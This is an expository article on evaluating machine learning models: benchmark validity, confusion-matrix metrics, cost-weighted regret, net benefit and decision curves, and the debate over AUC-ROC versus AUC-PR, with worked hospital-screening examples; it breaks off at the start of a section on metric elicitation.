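# Choosing and Improving Evaluation Metrics for Machine Learning Models

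## What an evaluation metric is and what makes it valid

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns a machine learning model's outputs on a test into a number. A model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. Developers give it inputs for which they know the desired outputs, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal settings, called parameters, until its outputs are close to the desired ones. Language models learn to continue text in this way, and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Developers have no proof that a model will do well on new inputs, so they test it on some and use the metric to score the results.

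The test set is the inputs that developers hold back from training for evaluation, and the task is what the model must do with them, such as translating a sentence or finding a tumour in a scan. A benchmark is a set of test tasks together with the metric that scores them. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a community of researchers must have adopted it as a shared way of comparing methods. The paper traces benchmarking to the 1960s, when buyers ran the same program on several computers to decide which one to purchase. Language researchers adopted the practice in the 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, sponsored shared tests for speech recognition and machine translation. Groups that had updated their results about twice a year could then evaluate an experiment every hour.

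Training adjusts a model step by step to reduce a number called the training loss. A language model's loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Developers rarely want a low loss for its own sake, and the loss and the metric can diverge, so that one can improve while the other gets worse. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a language model with 6 billion parameters for 100 passes over a set of school maths problems, and tracked three numbers on problems outside that set. The loss soon began to get worse. The share of problems that the model solved in a single attempt kept rising almost throughout, but the share that it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues wanted many varied attempts to choose from, so they stopped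 after two passes.

### From a wish to a number

The problems in that experiment come from GSM8K, a benchmark that many developers went on to use. It is now outdated. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declared benchmarks made of text-only problems with easily graded answers obsolete, because models had become too good at them. But GSM8K is simple enough to show all the parts of a benchmark. It has about 8,500 problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic.

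Suppose a company wants an assistant that can help children with their homework. It has to name a quality the assistant needs, find a task that requires this quality, and choose a way to score each answer. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) call these the phenomenon, the task and the metric. The company then averages the scores and uses the average to decide which model to buy. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. An answer earns 1 if its final number equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and the benchmark score is the average.

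Each link can introduce error. The item score ignores the working, so a model that reaches the right number by bad reasoning earns the point, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge. The score also depends on the recorded answer being correct. In one sample problem from their paper, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six, where three people drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five. They drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36 cans, leaving 14. The paper's solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the total drunk and arrives at 11, so exact match would mark 14 wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors that invalidate them. The average then gives a two-step problem the same weight as an eight-step one, and the company's decision depends on homework problems resembling those in the test.

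A score is a measurable proxy for the target, which is the quality or result people care about. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a case from US healthcare in which the proxy did not match the target. Some health systems offer extra help to patients with complex conditions and use models to pick the patients who would benefit most. Many of these models predict what a patient's care will cost, on the assumption that patients with greater needs cost more. But a patient with poor access to care may cost little however ill they are. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs were not in comparable health. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this problem.

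### The four counts behind a yes-or-no score

Even with a sound task and correct answers on file, the rule for combining item scores can mislead. Take a test on 1,000 people, 10 of them ill, and a model that calls everyone healthy. A confusion matrix sorts its predictions into four counts:

| | Prediction: ill | Prediction: healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Actually ill (10 people) | 0 true positives | 10 false negatives |
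| Actually healthy (990 people) | 0 false positives | 990 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, which is the number of true positives plus true negatives divided by the total number of predictions. Here accuracy is (0 + 990) / 1,000, or 99%, even though the model found none of the positive cases.

Now suppose that another model finds 8 of the 10 ill people and raises a false alarm about 40 healthy ones. It has 8 true positives, 2 false negatives, 40 false positives and 950 true negatives, and its accuracy is 95.8%. Accuracy therefore ranks it below the model that does nothing. Most doctors would disagree with that ranking, because missing an illness usually does more harm than a false alarm. Accuracy gives both errors the same weight, which is a bad assumption in this setting.

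### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to measure abstract qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The quality that a test is supposed to measure is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about that quality. The idea also applies to AI because, as Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics rather than how it does on a particular maths benchmark.

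Validity is different from reliability. A metric is reliable if repeated measurements of an unchanged thing give about the same number. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A metric that unreliable can hardly be valid, but being reliable doesn't make a metric valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score every time while leaving out much of what it should cover.

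Evidence for validity comes in several kinds. Lists differ in length, and these five turn up in most of them:

- Face validity means that the test and its scores look plausible. GSM8K passes easily, since its questions look like school maths.
- Content validity means that the test covers everything important in the quality. AIME, a maths exam that pupils sit without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so Bean and colleagues warn that a benchmark built from it would not show how models cope with large numbers.
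- Predictive validity means that scores forecast something outside the test. High marks on medical exam questions did not predict how well models handled real clinical records, according to research that *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites.
- Convergent validity means that scores agree with other sound measures of the same quality. Sarah Wysocki, another teacher in Jacobs and Wallach's account, got a low score from a statistical model and excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents.
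- Discriminant validity means that scores do not simply follow some other quality. On some maths tests, models' scores rise and fall with how often particular numbers occur in their training data, a correlation that Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, list as a threat to validity.

None of these gives a yes-or-no answer. Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity is a matter of degree, and it also depends on what claim the scores are used to support. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions. They are less confident that its scores show logical reasoning in general, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. They add that models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original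 questions had leaked into training data.

### How benchmark builders handle validity

Bean and colleagues then examined how often benchmark developers attend to any of this. They searched 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, none later than 2024, and found 2,189 with keywords related to benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to discard off-topic articles, which left 522. On 50 articles that people had already labelled, the model's choices had an F1 score of 84%, which falls with both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions. Twenty-nine experts divided the 522 articles among themselves and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

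One reviewer coded each article against a list of questions about its phenomenon, task, metric and claims. The team coded 46 articles twice to check how far the answers depended on the reviewer. The mean kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was .524, where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. In the version of kappa they used, .524 on a question with two possible answers means that two reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. That is modest agreement for results reported as percentages to one decimal place. The large differences in the results can hold despite this, and factual answers, such as whether an article contains a statistical test, are probably more reliable than judgements, such as whether a definition is contested.

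Only about four in ten of the 445 articles defined what they meant to measure in a way the field broadly agrees on. Although 78.2% gave a definition, the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the test items came from whatever data was convenient, and in another 27.0%, some of them did.

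Exact matching was a metric in 81.3% of the benchmarks and the only metric in 40.7%. Language models acting as graders, or AI judges, appeared in 17.1%, and human ratings in 13.0%. Exact matching takes few resources, is repeatable, and suits questions with one right answer that can be written only one way. How well it suits other questions depends on the task, and Bean and colleagues ask benchmark builders to justify how their metric fits the task.

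Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without these, readers often cannot tell whether a reported difference is noise, although *EvalSafetyGap* observes that not every such difference is. On 1,000 independent questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, which is wider than many of the gaps that developers advertise.

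Of the articles, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, though even an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones could count as evidence. About a third compared their benchmark with others on the same subject (35.2%), and similar shares compared it with human performance (32.4%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%).

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from these figures that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks largely useless and misleading. The review does not go that far. It counts what authors wrote down, and a benchmark may still track its target well even if its authors never defended it. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of those that developers quote most. The figures do show that readers cannot assume anyone has checked what a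 new benchmark's score means.

### Evaluation as social science

One response is to adopt methods from fields that have dealt with such problems for longer. Jacobs and Wallach proposed this for fairness, and Wallach and colleagues extend it to the evaluation of generative AI. They separate four levels. The background concept is the loose set of meanings a word has. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that links the word to observable things. The instruments are the measurement procedures, such as instructions for annotators and rules for combining results. The measurements are the numbers those procedures produce.

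Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematise it, a team picks particular groups and lists patterns of language, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. The instruments might be trained annotators who count those patterns and a formula that sums the counts. Separating these steps helps when people disagree. A disabled person who hasn't read any code can object that the list omits a pattern, such as calling disabled people "inspirational". An auditor can find a bug in the sum without deciding what counts as demeaning.

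Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. For two popular tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, crowdworkers received only a general definition of a stereotype and had to decide the rest themselves, including whether a true generalisation about a group counts. The MATH benchmark starts from problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath starts from possible contributions to research, so two scores for "mathematical reasoning" may measure different things.

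Raji and colleagues make a related argument against benchmarks of general ability. Their title alludes to a children's book in which a Sesame Street character visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, but finds arbitrary rooms, such as one for carrots. They see the same mistake in treating ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, as a test of visual understanding, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, as a test of language understanding. Any dataset is finite and comes from particular sources, and its makers often choose tasks because the data are available. DARPA's early tests avoided this problem because they represented a specific job, so people could judge whether the test resembled the job. Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, but they object to calling them general.

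Wallach and colleagues argue that flawed evaluations that "kind of work" are no longer enough once AI systems are in wide use. This is a reason to want better measurement, but it doesn't show that their framework provides it, and they caution that better measurements will not inevitably improve how people build or use AI. The social sciences also don't offer a single method to borrow. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes rival accounts of construct validity. In one, a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs, and researchers test whether scores correlate as the network predicts. In another, researchers ask what evidence and assumptions link a score to a particular interpretation and use.

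### Why benchmarks worked anyway

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the method as one simple trick: split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, rank models on the test set, and let their builders compete. In an essay of the same title, he lists the complaints about benchmarks, including narrow goals, biased data, poor transfer to the real world and Goodhart's law (a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it), and accepts them all. Statisticians would have kept the test sets private, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet and reused them for years.

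The field still advanced, and ImageNet guided improvements in image recognition for nearly a decade under heavy competition. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that benchmark-driven research earned its first Nobel Prize in 2024. Hardt argues that benchmarks succeeded because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores do not. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, as they do on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. On this view, a benchmark can be a poor measure of "visual understanding" and still show which of two methods is better.

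*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), which presents Hardt's argument as an alternative to its own, points out that rankings are stable only if all the models learned from the same data. Each language model developer gathers its own data from the internet, so a weaker model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt acknowledges this problem and suggests training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test. He also warns that the earlier stability of rankings does not extend to benchmarks that merge many tasks into one ranking.

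Hardt and the social-science camp disagree much less than they appear to, because scores serve different purposes. A researcher choosing between two designs only needs to know which is better, but a hospital needs to know whether the better of two models is good enough to use on patients, which can't be determined from a ranking.

Both views bear on whether rankings agree across tests that share a label, and Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined this for language models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, sorted the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, and correlated the resulting rankings. On benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, the rankings agreed well, much as Hardt would expect. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as with one another, so the separate labels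 added little information. On safety benchmarks, rankings under a single label often agreed weakly or not at all. Desai and colleagues caution that a concept such as bias may have several independent parts, in which case weak agreement does not indicate that the benchmarks are badly constructed. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which raises strong models' scores on almost every test. Kearns finds that effect so large that standard statistical methods for extracting separate capabilities from benchmark scores mostly recover model size.

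Benchmarks with the same score format (multiple choice, exact match on a free answer, or an AI judge) also tended to rank models similarly. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with regression weights of 0.275 and 0.138. When Desai and colleagues classified format only by whether an AI judge did the scoring, its weight rose to 0.526 and concept no longer contributed.

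They also tested whether individual benchmarks measure what they are labeled as measuring. BBQ is a test of social bias with items like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together; who is strong? The right answer is that it's impossible to tell. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, so a buyer who uses it to choose the less biased of two models may instead be choosing the one that reasons better.

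## Choosing a metric for yes-or-no predictions

A buyer can pick the wrong model even when the test is sound, because two metrics can rank the same predictions differently. A model that screens for a disease, for example, usually gives each person a score, often a probability of being ill, and the hospital chooses a threshold above which a score counts as a yes. Lowering the threshold finds more ill people but also raises more false alarms, so which model is better depends on how much missed cases and false alarms each matter.

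Suppose that two models screen the same 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. Model A flags 80 people and model B flags 210:

| | True positives (TP) | False positives (FP) | False negatives (FN) | True negatives (TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 40 | 880 |
| Model B | 90 | 120 | 10 | 780 |

### What the common formulas count

Five common metrics use only these counts and the total number of people, N:

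| Metric | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Because accuracy weighs both errors equally, calling all 1,000 people healthy would again beat a useful model, with 90% to B's 87%.

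Precision is the share of flagged people who are ill, and recall is the share of ill people whom the model flags. Medical papers call them positive predictive value and sensitivity. Precision suits uses where acting on a yes is expensive and missing a case does little harm, and recall suits the opposite situation. Either can mislead when used alone, because a model that flags only its surest case can reach 100% precision, and one that flags everybody has 100% recall.

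Precision also depends on how common the illness is in the test set. In the guide *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) kept a model's error rates on ill and on healthy people fixed and made the illness rarer. Precision fell from 0.889 when half the people were ill to 0.008 when one in 1,000 was. A model's precision on a test set where many people are ill can therefore be much higher than its precision at a clinic where few visitors are.

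F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low. Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* for cases where both errors matter equally or nobody has stated a preference. But F1 weights the two errors in an odd way. It equals twice the number of ill people flagged, divided by the number of ill people plus the number of flagged people. Flagging one more person adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if that person is ill. On average this raises F1 whenever the person's chance of being ill is more than half the current F1, which is 33% for A and 29% for B. The relative weight of false alarms and missed cases therefore depends on how well the model already does, not on the disease.

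The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between predictions and truth. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for predictions that are always wrong. It includes true negatives, which F1 leaves out, and swapping the labels "ill" and "healthy" doesn't change it. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a more balanced summary when one class is much larger than the other.

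Model A has higher accuracy, F1 and Matthews correlation, but none of these metrics accounts for the consequences of the hospital's errors. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for A than the hospital might think.

### Regret and the cost ratio

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) start from the decision in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They borrow a cost model from a 1922 paper on weather warnings. Acting on a warning costs C whether or not the storm comes, and a storm without a warning does damage L. Even a perfect forecaster pays C for every storm. Compared with perfect prediction, then, a false alarm wastes C and a missed storm costs an extra L − C. Dividing both by L gives the weights c and 1 − c, where c = C / L is the cost ratio. Regret is the average of these costs over all cases:

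R(c) = c × FP/N + (1 − c) × FN/N

At c = 0.1, one missed case counts as nine false alarms. A's regret is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.038 and B's is 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.021, so B is better. B finds 30 more ill people than A but also gives 100 more false alarms, so the models tie when one missed case counts as 100/30, or about 3.3, false alarms. This happens at c = 3/13, or about 0.23. B is better for a hospital that counts a missed case as more than 3.3 false alarms.

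The hospital could also flag everyone or flag no one, and the table includes the regret of doing so:

| Cost ratio c | False alarms per missed case | A | B | Flag everyone | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.040 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.038 | 0.021 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 3/13 | 3.3 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.208 | 0.077 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.065 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.720 | 0.020 |

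Each of the four options is the best choice at some cost ratio.

Accuracy corresponds to the row for c = 1/2. Both weights are then 1/2, so R(1/2) = (FP + FN) / 2N. This is half the share of wrong predictions, so accuracy = 1 − 2 × R(1/2), which is 1 − 2 × 0.030 = 0.94 for A and 1 − 2 × 0.065 = 0.87 for B. Flores and colleagues point out that choosing a prostate cancer screening model by accuracy amounts to treating erectile dysfunction, a side effect of unnecessary treatment, as half as bad as death.

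The cost ratio also determines the best threshold. If a person has probability p of being ill, flagging them has an expected cost of c × (1 − p) and not flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − c) × p. The two are equal when p = c. So if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies, the hospital should flag everyone whose probability is at least c. If A gives probabilities, a hospital with c = 0.1 could lower A's threshold to 10%, and it should count both models' errors at that threshold before choosing between them. The hospital first has to determine its cost ratio, which requires separate methods.

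### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers usually make the same comparison with net benefit. At a threshold t,

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

The last factor is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive, which is 1/9 at t = 0.1. A's net benefit is 0.060 − 0.020/9 = 0.058, and B's is 0.090 − 0.120/9 = 0.077. The difference of 0.019 means switching from A to B is worth as much as finding 19 more ill people per 1,000 with no extra false alarms. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals the prevalence (the share of people who are ill) minus R(c)/(1 − c), so net benefit and regret always rank models the same way at a given threshold.

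Decision curve analysis plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that doctors consider reasonable. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) apply it to ADNEX in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Guidelines often recommend advanced surgery when this probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% to 40%.

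In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, ADNEX at the 10% threshold flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones. Its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving everyone advanced surgery. The difference is small because the 296 unnecessary advanced operations avoided with ADNEX count, at nine to one, only as much as finding 33 cancers, and the model misses 20. On the decision curve, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

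ADNEX also underestimated the risk in this group, where 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation all got worse at the 10% threshold. The corrected probabilities were higher, so more women crossed the threshold, which meant more false alarms and fewer missed cancers. That is an improvement if one missed cancer counts as much as nine false alarms, but not under the weights built into those metrics. A developer who chose between the two versions by F1 would have kept the worse probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures and warn against 15. Only F1 failed both of their tests, which are whether correct probabilities get the best expected score and whether the measure either covers only statistical performance or takes proper account of costs.

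### Averaging over thresholds

Developers often have to choose a model before anyone has chosen a threshold. Many then report AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores. As Van Calster and colleagues note, dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC-ROC at 0.91, although no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

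If A and B give only a yes or a no, their AUC-ROC is the average of recall and the share of healthy people whom the model clears. This average is 0.79 for A and 0.88 for B, so B ranks higher. It equals 1 − R(0.1)/0.18, so it ranks models by their regret at c = 0.1, which is the prevalence in the example. If 300 of the 1,000 people were ill, the average would rank models by their regret at c = 0.3, even if a missed case did as much harm as before.

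For models with graded scores, the weights depend on the model as well. Hand (2009) made this objection in *Measuring classifier performance*. In the form that Flores and colleagues give for a calibrated model,

AUC-ROC = 1 − (average of R(s) over everyone's score s) / (2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence))

The average treats each person's score as a cost ratio and uses the model's regret at that ratio. If one model gives most people scores near 0.02, its AUC-ROC mostly reflects its regret at cost ratios near 0.02. If another gives the same people scores near 0.10, its AUC-ROC mostly reflects its regret at cost ratios near 0.10. Comparing the two AUC-ROCs therefore weighs a missed cancer differently for each model, although the patients and the disease are the same. The scores estimate how likely an illness is and contain no information about how bad it would be to miss it.

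Hand proposed the H measure, which averages regret over a distribution of cost ratios that is the same for every model. His suggested distribution puts most weight near c = 0.5, which is far from the cost ratios that doctors use in screening.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri defended AUC-ROC in their reply to Hand, *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. A result in *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) shows how such an interpretation can work. If all cost ratios have equal weight, and the threshold is drawn from a particular distribution instead of being the best one for each cost ratio, the average loss is a linear transformation of AUC-ROC. This makes the weights the same for all models, but it describes a user who doesn't adjust the threshold to the costs, and few hospitals would want to work that way.

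The other defence is stronger, and the critics themselves leave room for it. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) limits the charge of incoherence to cases where a person's classification depends only on their own score and the threshold, and not on other people's scores. That condition fails when people compete for a fixed number of places, such as beds in intensive care. Suppose there are K places and P ill people. The model must flag exactly K people, so FP = K − TP and FN = P − TP. The total cost is

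c × (K − TP) + (1 − c) × (P − TP) = cK + (1 − c)P − TP

K, P and c are the same for every model, so the best model is the one with the most true positives, whatever the cost ratio. Suppose the hospital can scan only 80 people. Of the 80 people A flags, 60 are ill. If 50 of the 80 people with B's highest scores are ill, A is the better choice, even for a hospital that puts a very high priority on not missing cases. Precision and recall among the top K rank the models the same way, since both are TP divided by a constant. If K varies between hospitals or from day to day, the model's whole ordering of people matters, and AUC-ROC summarizes it reasonably well. This reasoning assumes that at least K people would benefit from a place.

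### Two questions that narrow the choice

Flores and colleagues draw two questions from these arguments for anyone choosing a metric. Can the user decide each case independently, or is there a fixed number of places to fill? Does the developer know the threshold, or the number of places, when choosing the model?

| | Independent decisions | Fixed number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number known | Net benefit (accuracy if c = 1/2) | Precision or recall among the top K |
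| Threshold or number uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC-ROC, AUC-PR |

The Brier score and log loss evaluate probabilities by averaging regret over all cost ratios. Flores and colleagues believe that most real uses have independent decisions and an uncertain threshold. But experts can often name a plausible range for the threshold, and then it makes sense to average regret over only that range.

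One test of this approach compared four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women above a certain risk, but different authorities have set the threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, adjusted to a threshold of 2%, had the highest regret averaged over all cost ratios, and its AUC-ROC of 0.591 was below the best model's 0.606. But between 1.66% and 3%, its average regret was about 18% lower than that of any other model. None of the four ranked women well, but a clinic choosing among them by AUC-ROC would have picked a worse model for these thresholds.

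Flores and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, to identify the metrics reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% reported accuracy at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61.3% did at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC-ROC and 33.6% reported accuracy. AUC-PR, the area under a curve of precision against recall, appeared in 8.7% of the papers at ICML, 2.9% at FAccT and 27.7% at CHIL. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score, log loss or similar scores.

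These counts are probably about right. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, confirmed the pattern, and the team checked a handful of papers by hand. Their conclusion that researchers mostly use metrics that don't fit the setting has less support. To establish it, they would have to know whether the decisions in each paper were independent. Sonnet's answers suggested that the great majority were, but the team left this out of the results because judging independence required more complex reasoning. Many conference papers also present a general method without a specific use in mind, so it's unclear which metric would have been right for them.

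### When positives are rare

Textbooks and courses often recommend AUC-PR over AUC-ROC when positives are rare. AUC-PR is the average precision over all levels of recall, and a random ordering scores about the same as the prevalence. Liu and colleagues repeat the advice in their 2026 guide, reasoning that the false positive rate divides false positives by the number of healthy people, so it can stay low even when there are many false positives.

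Suppose that A and B screen 10,000 people instead of 1,000, that 100 are still ill, and that both models keep their recall and false positive rates. A now has 220 false positives and B has 1,320. Precision drops to 21% for A and 6% for B, while AUC-ROC stays the same. B still finds 30 more cases than A, but it now raises 1,100 more false alarms. B is therefore better only if one missed case is worse than 37 false alarms, up from 3.3 when they screened 1,000 people.

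A hospital that looks only at AUC-ROC would overlook this, but AUC-PR isn't necessarily the remedy. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the advice is wrong as a general rule. The paper rewrites both metrics as averages over the ill people. Each ill person's score t, used as a threshold, gives a false positive rate. AUC-ROC is 1 minus the average of these rates. AUC-PR divides each rate by the share of all people who score above t before averaging, then multiplies the average by the share of healthy people and subtracts the result from 1. The share of healthy people is the same for every model on a given test, so the two metrics compare models differently only because of the division, which gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking.

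For example, suppose a model ranks ten people by how likely they are to be ill, and the two who are ill come second and fifth. AUC-ROC is 0.75, because an ill person outranks a healthy one in 12 of the 16 possible pairs. Average precision, a common estimate of AUC-PR, is the mean of 1/2 and 2/5, or 0.45. Moving either ill person up one place raises AUC-ROC to 0.81. Average precision rises to 0.70 if the higher-ranked one moves up, but only to 0.50 if the lower-ranked one does.

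Whether the top of the ranking deserves this extra weight depends on the use. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC-PR when false positives are much worse than missed cases, for example when chemists pick a few molecules for costly experiments. In early cancer screening, missed cases are the main worry, so thresholds are low. Corrections at the top of the ranking don't change who gets missed, so AUC-PR rewards the wrong improvements, however rare the cancer is. Van Calster and colleagues also argue that the harm from each kind of error depends on the medical decision and not on prevalence, which is a property of the population.

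McDermott and colleagues also warn that AUC-PR can favour groups in which positives are more common, since more of their members have high scores. They proved this for an extreme case and then simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. Repeatedly choosing changes by AUC-PR improved the ranking mostly within the 5% group, and in one version it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Choosing by AUC-ROC improved the ranking within both groups. The simulated groups had at most 200 members each, so the 1% group contained about two positives. On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, and the bias grew as the difference in prevalence increased. This is a good reason to check results for each group, but the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

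The team then searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim about AUC-PR. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

Recent papers still follow this advice. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUC-ROC because a small false positive rate can still mean that most detections are false. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on a heart condition, makes average precision its main metric, partly because screening acts on the cases ranked highest. Both reasons concern how the model will be used, and neither shows that rarity alone is a sufficient reason. Average precision is also hard to estimate when there are few positives, and *Resolving power* (2023) questions whether its focus on the highest-ranked cases is worth a less precise estimate. *Development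 and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which reports on a competition to detect early signs of cancer in the oesophagus, sides with McDermott and colleagues. It adds that neither AUC-ROC nor the area under the precision-recall curve shows how much work the false positives would cause. Counting false positives at a realistic prevalence and threshold does show this, as with the 1,320 people whom B would send for unnecessary tests.

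Researchers disagree about which metric to use when nobody knows how serious each kind of error is. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC-ROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, because it gives every correction equal weight. Flores and colleagues would use the Brier score or log loss, which also penalise badly calibrated probabilities. The better choice probably depends on what happens after the comparison. AUC-ROC suits a hospital that will recalibrate the model on its own patients, because recalibration can fix poor calibration but not a poor ranking. If doctors will take the probabilities at face value, calibration matters from the start. In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every medical study report both AUC-ROC and a calibration plot, along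 with net benefit with a decision curve and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the disease.

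## Finding out which trade-offs people want

A hospital can't compare models by regret or net benefit until it knows how many false alarms a missed case is worth, and few doctors have that number ready. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) proposed inferring it from choices. A doctor looks at the results of two classifiers (models that sort cases into classes such as "ill" and "healthy") and says which one she would rather use. Her answers over a series of pairs reveal the weight she implicitly gives to each kind of error. This method, called metric elicitation, uses pairs because people are often inaccurate when they rate one thing on an absolute scale.

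The simplest version assumes that the doctor trades errors at a constant rate. Her metric is then linear:

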